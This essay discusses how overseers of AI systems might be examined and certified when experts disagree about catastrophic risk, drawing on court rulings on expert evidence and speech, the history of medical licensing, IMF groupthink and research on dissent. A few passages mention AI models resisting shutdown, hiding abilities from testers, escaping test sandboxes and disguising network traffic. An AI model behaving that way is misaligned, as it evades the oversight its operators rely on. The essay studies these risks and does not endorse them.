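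In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), a suit over birth defects blamed on the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned general acceptance among scientists as the deciding test for scientific testimony. It told judges to make sure that such testimony is reliable as well as relevant, and suggested asking whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it and how often the method gives wrong answers. General acceptance still counts in an expert's favour. Judges must focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate".

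That closely resembles the idea behind a reasoning-based examination. Four years later, the same court found that it could not separate method from conclusion so neatly.

Robert Joiner, an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, often put his hands into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. Some of the fluid contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978. In 1991, Joiner learned he had lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts testified that PCBs had probably contributed to the cancer. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court went through their evidence study by study.

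| Who or what the researchers studied | What they found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Infant mice | Cancer after exposure to PCBs | Massive injected doses, and a different cancer from Joiner's |
| Workers at an Italian capacitor plant | More lung cancer deaths than expected | The researchers saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the plant |
| Workers at Monsanto's PCB plant | Somewhat more lung cancer deaths than expected | The increase was not statistically significant |
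| Norwegian cable workers | Significantly more lung cancer deaths | They worked with a mineral oil, and the study did not mention PCBs |
| People exposed to PCBs in Japan | Significantly more lung cancer deaths | They had also swallowed toxic rice oil |

The trial judge had excluded the experts' opinions. An appeal court objected that he had merely drawn different conclusions from the same research, which was the jury's job. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, because "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another". Experts may extrapolate from data, but a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. Lawyers describe this as too great an "analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

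In his partial dissent in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner*, Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that each study was unpersuasive by itself but insisted that method and conclusion are as distinct as means and ends. He asked why a court should exclude qualified experts who had reached their conclusions by an acceptable method. This is a good question because several weak studies can together support a conclusion that none of them supports alone, and a judge who dislikes a conclusion can nearly always find a gap between it and the evidence.

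The judges who revise the federal rules have since moved further from Stevens's position. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, requires whoever offers an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions, including that the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts. The committee behind the amendment complained that many courts had been leaving these matters to the jury.

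Experts on both sides of the AI dispute can leave an analytical gap between their evidence and their conclusions. A concerned expert might cite a laboratory test in which researchers told a model to pursue its goal at all costs, and conclude that an ordinary customer-service agent will resist being switched off. But the model in the test got a much stronger instruction than an ordinary agent would, just as the mice got a much larger dose. A sceptic might cite a thousand uneventful uses of a coding assistant, and conclude that a more capable agent with access to bank accounts is safe. Both conclusions may be true, but neither follows from the evidence given.

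An examiner therefore can't ignore conclusions completely. The invented exam on the coding agent gave two of its 20 marks for voting consistently with one's reasons, to check for this kind of gap. The risk that Stevens saw remains, because examiners may be quicker to see a gap when they reject the conclusion. Appeal courts do little about this, since they overturn a judge's ruling on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion. If one judge admitted an expert's evidence and another excluded it, both rulings could stand. An examining body can do better by having someone from each side mark every script.

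Treating the two sides alike also doesn't guarantee an even result in court. A judge who took Daubert's questions seriously might exclude both the forecast of 0.12% and the forecast of 20%, since nobody knows the error rate of either. Whoever bears the burden of proof would then lose for lack of evidence, whether that is the concerned trying to prove that a model is dangerous or the developer trying to prove that it is safe. A board that adopted the courts' rules would have to decide who bears that burden, and the concerned and the sceptics would probably disagree about that too.

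### Licensing and point of view

American states license many professions and could one day license AI overseers. The First Amendment restricts what views a state can impose on the people it licenses.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required certain crisis pregnancy centres to post notices telling patients that the state paid for some abortions. California argued that the speech of licensed professionals deserves less protection than other speech. The court disagreed, but it allowed easier review for laws that make professionals disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial speech and for laws on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally.

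In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors, defined as any attempt to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The law explicitly allowed counsellors to support a minor's exploration of identity or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, wanted to help those who wished to change. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, regulates speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts had not reviewed it strictly enough.

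The court sent the case back to the lower courts without striking down the ban. Those courts must now apply strict scrutiny, so Colorado must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail. The ruling does not affect the ban on physical treatments because Chiles had not challenged it.

In his majority opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications a person needs, and that a state's interest in these "does not automatically entail a right to dictate a professional's point of view". Malpractice suits also differ from Colorado's law, because the patient has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Gorsuch also pointed out that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. He argued that, by Colorado's reasoning, a state at that time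 could probably have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, thought this would make professional standards unworkable. She wrote that a state may surely stop a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less, even though that rule also targets a viewpoint. In her view, regulators can't set a standard of care unless they are allowed to "choose sides". Justice Elena Kagan voted with the majority but wrote that a law regulating what professionals talk about, without favouring one opinion, would raise a "different and more difficult question".

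### State and private qualifications for AI overseers

Suppose California made auditors affirm, as a condition of their licence, that advanced AI may escape human control. After *Chiles*, a sceptical auditor would have a strong case against the state. A concerned auditor would have an equally strong one if another state revoked her licence for warning clients about extinction. Kagan concluded that the First Amendment would apply in the same way to a mirror image of Colorado's law.

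A state could much more safely test whether candidates can explain why some researchers expect a loss of control, and why others disagree, than test which view candidates hold. It is less clear whether courts would uphold a rule against calling an untested model safe. The state would say it was enforcing competence, while an auditor who believes such models are harmless could say it was punishing her opinion. The outcome may depend on whether the rule covers what she did, such as signing a report without tests, or what she thinks of the danger.

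*Chiles* concerned what a licensed counsellor may say to clients, not what a person must show to get a licence, so applying it to an examination is an inference. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will reach well beyond conversion therapy. The decision might also apply differently to California's two tiers. A test of opinion for the compulsory register would keep people out of work, whereas an auditor without the voluntary designation can still work, and the state could argue that it is only choosing whom to recommend.

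None of this would bind a private certifier, because the First Amendment restricts governments. The White House accord's six signatories could agree on a qualification that only people worried about AI risk, or only sceptics, would pass, and a rejected candidate would have no free-speech claim against them. Other laws might still help the candidate, such as competition law if the companies acted together to shut out auditors. If a state required the certificate by law, a court might treat its requirements as the state's own, and the First Amendment could then apply.

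### Where medicine is a poor guide

The Bolam jury did not settle whether patients should have relaxants during electroconvulsive therapy. Doctors eventually did, because they could see how often patients broke bones with and without the drugs, and relaxants are now routine. Courts can tolerate two schools of medicine partly because later results may show which was better. Nobody has comparable results for AI catastrophe. A responsible body of doctors has also earned some deference by treating patients successfully, whereas neither school of AI experts has a record of preventing catastrophes or of correctly predicting that none would occur.

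Medicine has also settled who belongs to the profession, although only after long disputes over licensing. A court that wants to count respected surgeons can start from a register. AI has no such register, and its experts disagree about whether one should include a philosopher who studies machine goals or an engineer who has never read a safety paper. Whoever draws up the list can make either school look marginal by choosing whom to include.

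A surgeon's choice of tourniquet affects one patient at a time, and other patients can choose a surgeon from the other school of thought. If one company releases a model that causes a catastrophe, people who preferred a more cautious approach suffer too. Negligence law also acts after an injury and relies on someone being left to sue. It can improve practice through many small cases, but it can't do much about a harm that might happen once and kill most of the people involved.

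These differences matter less for the ordinary parts of an overseer's job. Companies can count escapes, missed reports and failed filters, and compare the overseers who caught them with those who did not. If a director approves an agent because it had 50 clean runs, and the agent then damages a customer's network, a court could ask whether any responsible body of evaluators accepts that practice and whether 50 clean runs are enough statistical evidence to justify the approval.

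## When is it right to certify a single school of thought?

American medical boards certify one school of medicine. None of them asks candidates how a homeopath would treat pneumonia, and few people want them to be neutral between that school and its old rivals. An examining body for AI overseers could likewise decide that the concerned or the sceptics are right, and test candidates on that side's methods and conclusions. The *Chiles* ruling would make this hard for an American state, but a private certifier could do it now.

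### Looking for what one doesn't expect

Experts concerned about AI risk can argue for openly certifying their view on the grounds that people who think a risk is impossible will not look for it. Many of the questions a director asks are voluntary. If she believes that no AI system could hide its abilities from its testers, she is unlikely to ask whether anyone checked, and the board minutes will record no problem.

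Experiments on visual search support this. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed about 7% of them when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found that the rarity of tools mostly made volunteers less willing to report one, and that they could still see one about as well. An overseer who expects no danger may likewise need a lot of evidence before she reports any. But people who expect to find something also raise more false alarms. A concerned director might catch an agent disguising its network traffic, but also have engineers investigate several harmless log entries.

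### False balance

The concerned can also argue that treating unequal positions as equal misleads people. The best-known evidence is *Balance as Bias* (2004), in which Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analysed 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view by the end of that period, so this coverage would have made them seem more divided than they were.

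Hearing from one expert on each side can mislead people about how much experts agree, even when they have the correct figures. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. These participants were worse than those who saw only the numbers at distinguishing claims that nearly all the economists accepted from claims that divided them. A training course that gives each side one lecture could mislead directors in the same way.

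Calling a balance false, though, requires knowing that the positions are unequal. Reporters covering climate change could learn this from the scientific literature. On AI, 51% of respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, so a lecture for each side looks about right. Some narrower claims are better established. AI companies have themselves documented agents breaking out of test environments, so a course that gave equal time to someone who denied it would be misleading. An examining body can take a side on that claim without taking one on human extinction.

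### The sceptics' mirror argument

Sceptics can reply that an overseer convinced of doom is no better, because she can't weigh the harm done by delay. Suppose a hospital wants to use a new model to check prescriptions, and its doctors estimate that a three-month delay would let through errors that harm 40 patients. An overseer who is certain that the release would end in disaster would vote the same way if the figure were 4,000, so she has no reason to ask for it. Clean tests also can't change her mind if she attributes every one to deception by the model.

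Each argument is right about the people at one extreme. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can move an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%, and AI Impacts received both answers in 2023. But evidence can move even a tiny estimate above zero a long way. The lowest final estimate among the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project was 0.0001%. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not should raise that estimate to 0.1%, and a second, independent finding of the same strength should raise it to 50%.

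Few experts are at either extreme. Many of those who saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, so they have good reason to care about the benefits that delay would postpone. An examining body that wants to exclude people who can't learn could do so without choosing between the schools.

### Treating catastrophe as a live possibility

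One compromise would require only that overseers treat catastrophe as a live possibility. The philosopher William James gave that phrase a demanding meaning in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He called a hypothesis live if it strikes the person who hears it as a real possibility, and he measured this by her willingness to act on it. Whether a hypothesis is live therefore depends on the person as well as the evidence. In this sense the requirement tests what overseers believe, and LeCun could meet it only by misrepresenting his views.

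The standard could instead set requirements for conduct. An overseer would have to ask for the evidence on loss of control, read it, and follow up anything unexplained, whatever she expected to find. Many sceptics could accept that. The newsletter Big Technology says nobody can quantify the risk of AI killing everyone and calls the percentages science fiction "as of now". It still says that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it would be "unwise to discount these fears completely". In a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise ask governments to watch for a danger that they themselves doubt.

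Jordan is a harder case. He could ask for a shutdown test as he would for any machine with an off switch, but he might refuse to sign a form that described the test as a check for catastrophe. The examining body could leave the word "catastrophe" off the form.

A better objection from sceptics is that every hour a committee must spend on loss of control leaves an hour less for fraud, security and discrimination. They could object to a syllabus on the same grounds. The requirement is also hard to limit. If catastrophe qualifies because respected experts fear it, so does the outcome LeCun fears, in which a few companies control what everyone reads. People worried about catastrophe would also have to accept a matching duty to take seriously the possibility that a system is harmless and that delaying it will hurt people. Even Yudkowsky could probably accept this duty for today's models, since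 his prediction is about superhuman ones.

### How American medicine got a single school

In the nineteenth century, American patients could choose between several schools of medicine. Regular doctors, the forerunners of today's profession, were the largest group. Homeopaths followed the German doctor Samuel Hahnemann, who treated illnesses with extremely diluted doses of substances that cause similar symptoms. Eclectics relied mainly on plant remedies and opposed bloodletting and mercury. In 1847 the new American Medical Association forbade its members to consult with anyone whose practice rested on "an exclusive dogma", which mostly meant homeopaths.

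Regular physicians had little evidence at the time that they were better than homeopaths. Many still bled their patients and gave them calomel, a mercury compound. A homeopath's remedies probably did nothing, which was better for some patients than being bled or given calomel.

Most American states had dropped medical licensing by the mid-nineteenth century and brought it back from the 1870s onwards. Some gave each school of thought its own board. New York's law of 1890 created three, for regulars, homeopaths and eclectics. Candidates answered the same questions on subjects such as anatomy and chemistry, but the questions on treatment followed the teachings of the school they had chosen. This was an ingenious way to test shared knowledge without settling the dispute, but patients could learn very little from a licence about whether their doctor's treatments worked. New York merged the boards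 in 1907.

Separate boards would suit AI overseers less well than they suited homeopaths. A patient chose a homeopath for himself, but a company chooses an overseer whose mistakes may harm other people. If one board were concerned about AI risk and another sceptical, the company could hire from whichever gave it less trouble.

West Virginia had a single board. Its law admitted doctors who had practised in the state for ten years, passed the board's examination, or graduated from a reputable college of the school of medicine to which they belonged. Frank Dent had practised only since 1876, too short a time to qualify, but he held a diploma from an eclectic college in Cincinnati. The board decided that the college was not reputable. Dent kept practising, and a court fined him $50.

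In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld Dent's conviction. It reasoned that a state may demand qualifications if they suit the profession and people can attain them by reasonable study. The historian James Mohr explains in *Licensed to Practice* (2013) that the state's society of regular doctors had campaigned for the law, and that regulars controlled the board. The text of the law treated every school alike, but the regulars decided what "reputable" meant. California's agency will have similar power when it decides what counts as "sufficient technical expertise".

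### What justified the winner, and what was lost

By 1910, the winning school had much better evidence. In an early example, the Copenhagen doctor Johannes Fibiger tested a serum against diphtheria in 1896 and 1897 by giving it to patients admitted on alternate days. People could understand the results without knowing bacteriology. Of 239 patients who got the serum, 8 died (3%), compared with 30 of 245 who did not (12%).

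Abraham Flexner, an educator working for the Carnegie Foundation, inspected all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada and published his report in 1910. He wanted far fewer schools, with proper laboratories, teaching hospitals and stricter entry requirements. He denied that he was siding with regular medicine against its rivals. He wrote that modern medicine had as little sympathy for "allopathy" (the homeopaths' name for regular medicine) as for homeopathy, and accepted any treatment that could be shown to work.

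Later research supports his judgement of homeopathy. In 2015 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council reviewed the evidence and found no condition for which homeopathy was reliably effective. But West Virginia convicted Dent more than ten years before Fibiger's trial, so the regulars had begun excluding their rivals before they could prove that their own method was better.

Flexner's standards also led schools to close for reasons unrelated to homeopathy. The sociologist Paul Starr, in *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), counts 131 American medical schools in 1910 and 95 in 1915, though the decline had begun before the report. Poor schools could not afford the required laboratories. Of the seven medical schools for Black students, Flexner thought only Howard and Meharry worth developing, and the other five closed. Kendall Campbell and colleagues estimated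 in 2020 that those five could have trained between about 27,800 and 35,300 more doctors by 2019, depending on the growth rate assumed. Even a small part of that number would be a serious loss to patients whom many white doctors would not treat.

An AI standard could do similar damage without mentioning any school of thought. For example, if it required experience testing the most advanced models, it would exclude most university researchers, who rarely have access to them.

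### What the IMF missed

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its member countries of trouble, but it gave no clear warning of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called this failure a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post Mortem*. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the fund's work, explained why the fund had failed to warn its members.

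It found a high degree of groupthink, which it defined as the tendency of homogeneous, cohesive groups to think within one paradigm and not challenge its premises. The staff, mostly macroeconomists, shared the belief that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble, and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. Even after American house prices began to fall, the fund expected no repercussions for the financial system, according to VoxEU's *IMF’s psychodrama*.

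The evaluators point out that staff ignored or misread available figures on credit growth, borrowing by financial institutions, high-risk products and household finances, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. In April 2008 the fund estimated the financial sector's losses without any additional data access. Its preferred economic models included money and asset markets only in rudimentary form, and its macroeconomists undervalued colleagues who specialised in finance. In one survey, almost half of respondents in the departments that monitor individual countries said they seldom or never used the fund's own financial stability report.

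Disagreement was also risky. Several senior staff members thought that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and others noticed that nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that turned out wrong. In the survey that covered the financial stability report, most respondents said that their research had to agree with the fund's views.

The evaluators admit that they weighed these causes by subjective judgement, and hindsight must have helped them. Economists outside the fund had many of the same blind spots, so a few outsiders on the staff might not have been enough. No examination selected people for their faith in markets, although similar training may have had much the same effect.

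Both sides of the AI dispute can use this case. Those concerned about AI can point out that people who thought a disaster unlikely overlooked the evidence for it, while sceptics can point out that a close-knit group with one theory mistook its agreement for knowledge. The case should also worry anyone who wants to certify the concerned school, because the fund's staff did have a disaster in mind. They expected that imbalances in world trade and lending might cause a disorderly fall in the dollar, and the evaluators suspect that this focus made them ignore signs of other risks. Similarly, an overseer who watches closely for an AI agent that acts to preserve itself might miss the danger from a badly made one that is connected to a power station.

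In their reply, the IMF's staff listed changes including compulsory stability assessments for the most important financial centres and more research on the links between finance and the wider economy (IMF 2011). These changes made staff examine a risk they had neglected without requiring anyone to believe another crisis was coming.

### How closed is the AI safety field?

A body that certified the concerned school would take many of its examiners and much of its teaching material from the AI safety field. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that this field grew out of overlapping communities interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that present decisions should give great weight to the far future). They describe these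 communities as a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, sustained by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* there, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading papers on the AI safety community's forums. She could do all of this without meeting anyone who rejects the community's premises. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out other communities, so their paper can't show that this one is unusually closed.

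In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller compare AI safety with AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords to sort researchers into the two fields, based on 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, many more than would be expected by chance. Ethics researchers kept to their own field almost as much as safety researchers did (68.2% against 73.5%), so an examining body would still have this problem if it hired its examiners from AI ethics.

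Funding is concentrated as well. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism also pays for many of the programmes that train safety researchers. Researchers often live with, work with and date one another. The AI Alignment Forum, one of their main places of discussion, already practises a kind of certification by one school, since an author must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join, and a job in AI alignment is not enough.

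People in the field have reasons for working this way. Until recently, most academics dismissed their subject as fringe, and American federal agencies still show little interest in funding it, so researchers rely on private donors. Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. As a result, fewer strangers have tried to find mistakes in the field's work. That doesn't make its conclusions wrong, and researchers who believe they have only a few years may be right to skip the journals.

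Others deny that the field is so uniform. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, finds members in many countries and disciplines, including people who build AI and could lose money if governments restrict it. But he admits that the community has no precise boundary, and he counts people who have merely raised similar doubts, so the group is bound to look varied.

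*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) offers better evidence of variety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases in November 2023 and added influential papers from elsewhere, for a total of 383 works on AI safety. The largest of their eight categories dealt with noisy data and outliers, which can make a system's answers unreliable. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, included the work on building agents that accept correction. They conclude that AI safety extends ordinary engineering practice, and that defining it by existential risk may drive away useful researchers and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

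Their result depends on where they looked. They searched for words such as "robust", which appear in many papers by people who might never call themselves safety researchers, and they left out the forums and most of the unreviewed papers where people worried about AI risk do much of their work. The two studies therefore use the same name for rather different groups of people. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a broad definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and find it in tension with how people in the field often talk. California will need to choose a definition when it appoints "AI safety experts" to its working groups, and the broad one would admit many sceptics.

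### Do safety rules serve the largest companies?

LeCun suspects that rules based on fear of catastrophe will benefit the companies that already dominate. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

In other industries, fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, and one with $50 million pays 10%. A certificate could also favor large companies, because when few people hold it, the richest companies can outbid the others for them. The syllabus could favor some companies too. If candidates must agree that publishing a model's weights is irresponsible, a company that gives its models away will struggle to find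 a certified overseer who approves of its business, but one that sells access will not.

Legislators can reduce the first problem by exempting small companies, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. People concerned about AI risk also reply that warnings about extinction hurt the companies whose staff issue them. Big Technology argues that such talk would be terrible marketing because it may lead politicians to stop data centres from being built just as OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow quickly and prepare to go public. This is a good answer to people who call the warnings advertising, but it only partly answers LeCun, because a company may dislike the publicity and still welcome a rule that costs its rivals more.

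In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could then sell it illegally. The bootleggers' profits did not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. Likewise, proof that OpenAI gains from a competence standard would not show that the standard's syllabus is mistaken. It would be a reason to keep OpenAI from writing the syllabus, and LeCun's company has no better claim to write it, because it sells a rival technology.

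### Could a certifier know which school is right?

Certifying one school would be easier to defend if the certifier had a reliable way to choose it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined five kinds of evidence a novice might use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust.

A novice who compares two experts' arguments usually can't check the technical premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters can fake it. This sign doesn't help much with AI, since both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had answers to each other after eight weeks.

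She could also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that this works only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose that an expert, X, is four times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false. To find what a second expert, Y, adds by agreeing, multiply by

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X asserts it and it is false).

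If Y is equally reliable and works independently, this ratio is also 4, and the combined evidence favours the claim by 16 to 1. A novice who initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being true should move to 64%. If Y copies X, he agrees whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at the 31% she reached on X's word alone. More people copying X would add no further evidence. If Y checks some of X's reasoning and agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the ratio is 1.5 and she should move to 40%.

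Studies of the safety field suggest that its members' views are partly dependent on one another, but nobody knows how much. Sceptics' views may be dependent too, since many sceptics learned from the same teachers or start from the same historical record. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger one, so a survey majority would not settle the matter for either side.

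Credentials are even less useful here. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic facts that those authorities endorse. A certifier who picked the school with the better credentials would be following earlier certifiers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who disagree about AI risk, shared the Turing Award.

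Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But comparing experts' interests is much less useful when both have something to gain, and both sides of the AI dispute include people with money or careers at stake. A bias shared by a whole field is worse, because an outsider who asks for a second opinion will hear the same bias.

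Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. An ordinary person can't calculate when the next eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but she can look up on the predicted day and see whether it happens. Fibiger's mortality figures gave laymen a similar way to judge laboratory medicine. The AI schools have produced little comparable evidence. On the questions the Forecasting Research Institute could score, accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried a forecaster was.

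A certifier could hire experts to choose instead, but Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, notes that experts judge one another partly by their own opinions on the subject. Hinton would probably give higher ratings to researchers who are concerned about AI risk, and LeCun would probably give them to sceptics. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later response to Goldman's approach, agrees that outsiders have little hope of settling a technical question for themselves.

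Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether advanced AI would escape human control, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and how leading researchers assess it. An expert in the strong sense must be largely right about the primary questions, while an expert in the weak sense need only know the secondary ones thoroughly. A certifier can already examine candidates for weak expertise. To certify a school as expert in the strong sense, it would need something like Fibiger's figures. It could start collecting them by asking both sides, before each new model is tested, to predict how often the model will escape its sandbox.

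## Can a board be balanced even if its members are not neutral?

A company that can't find neutral directors could try to build a neutral board by appointing some people who are concerned about catastrophic risk and some who are sceptical of it. The White House accord allows this, since its clause on the board committee requires independence and does not mention opinions. Such a board may be fairer because both sides take part in the decision, and on some questions it should also be more accurate.

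### Why a mixed group can estimate better

Suppose five directors estimate how often attacks on a new model will get past its safeguards. Their answers are 2, 4, 10, 20 and 24%, which average 12%. Testers then run thousands of attacks, and 10% succeed.

| Estimate (%) | Error | Squared error | Distance from the average | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 | 64 | −10 | 100 |
| 4 | −6 | 36 | −8 | 64 |
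| 10 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 | 14 | 196 | 12 | 144 |
| Average | | 79.2 | | 75.2 |

The group's average is 2 points too high, so its squared error is 4, which is also 79.2 − 75.2. The two results always agree, as the social scientist Scott Page explained in *The Difference* (2007):

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

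The variance is the average squared distance in the last column. The result holds because each director's error is her distance from the group's average plus the error of that average. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice the product of the two parts. Distances from an average add up to zero, so the products cancel across the group, leaving only the squares.

Five sceptics who answered 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6% would have an average squared error of only 38, so they would be better judges individually than the mixed five. But their answers have a variance of only 2, so averaging them would reduce the squared error only to 36, compared with 4 for the mixed five. The mixed group does better because its members' mistakes largely offset one another, while the sceptics all guess too low.

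The equation holds for any set of estimates, however inaccurate, so it doesn't show that more variety always helps. If a sixth director joins the mixed five and estimates 90%, the variance rises from 75 to about 908, but the average squared error rises more, from 79 to about 1,133, so the group's squared error increases from 4 to 225. Each member of a mixed board therefore still has to be competent.

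The directors should also write down their estimates before they talk. Suppose the chair speaks first and says 24%, and the other four each move halfway towards her estimate. The group's average becomes 18% and its squared error becomes 64, although nobody has learned anything about the model.

### A catastrophe that happens once

This argument is harder to apply to p, the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe. Testers can measure how often attacks succeed, and in the example the true rate lay between the directors' estimates. A single release either leads to a catastrophe or doesn't, so the outcome is 100% or 0% and all the directors miss in the same direction. The two directors from the earlier example estimated 0.12% and 20%, which average about 10%. Both estimates are too high if nothing happens and too low if a catastrophe does. The equation still holds, but one outcome can't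 show whether 10% was a good estimate. The board would need a record of many similar releases, including some that ended in catastrophe, to judge that.

The result also depends on how the board averages the estimates. If it multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, as some forecasters prefer, the same estimates give about 1.7%. A board that had agreed to delay at any average above 5% would release under this method and delay under the other.

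Squared error is also a questionable measure here because it penalizes a risk estimate that is ten points too high as much as one that is ten points too low. People who fear extinction would say the low estimate is far worse, but someone whose hospital is waiting for the model might disagree.

So a mixed board can expect better estimates of things that will later be measured, such as escape rates. For p, the better argument for a mixed board is that disagreement may improve the directors' thinking.

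### Real dissent and assigned dissent

A board without a sceptic could ask one of its members to play the part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this approach in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Some groups included a person who really disagreed with the majority, while others included someone assigned to argue the same position as a devil's advocate. The groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions.

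In the three versions of the role-play, the other group members either did not know what the devil's advocate believed, knew that she disagreed with her own arguments, or knew that she agreed with them. Real dissent worked better than all three. The last comparison is the most surprising, because the devil's advocate was sincere, though the group also knew she was playing a role. In a companion experiment published the same year, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

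These were laboratory discussions, and having more ideas is different from making the right decision. Groups also tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied this bias in participants more like those in a boardroom, 201 managers and employees in groups of three. Real disagreement among the members reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did. In a later experiment by Schulz-Hardt's team, each member knew only some of the facts about several job candidates. Groups that started out divided chose the best candidate more often than groups that started out unanimous, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate.

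That last result suggests that a concerned director and a sceptical one could both be wrong about why an agent ignored a stop command, and still find the real reason because neither would accept the other's explanation. But the experiment was about sharing facts, and many arguments about catastrophic risk are between people who already have the same facts.

### Balance in American law

Since 1972, US law has required committees that advise the federal government to have balanced membership. The *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, as published by the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the viewpoints its members represent and in relation to the committee's work. It also requires provisions to keep the appointing authority and any special interest from inappropriately influencing the committee's advice.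 The Act does not bind a company's board.

The duty clearly applies to committees that Congress establishes. For those set up by the executive branch, it applies only "to the extent" applicable, and the National Academies point out that the act doesn't define this phrase. Agencies that choose to create a committee must write a plan for balancing it, according to GSA's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011).

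Such a plan requires an agency to find out what candidates think. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, held that committees must be balanced and must also be seen as balanced. It criticised GSA's guidance at the time for not covering what information would help agencies achieve this. It also found agencies appointing people as "representatives" of their field of expertise, which exempted those appointees from the conflict-of-interest review that expert members undergo.

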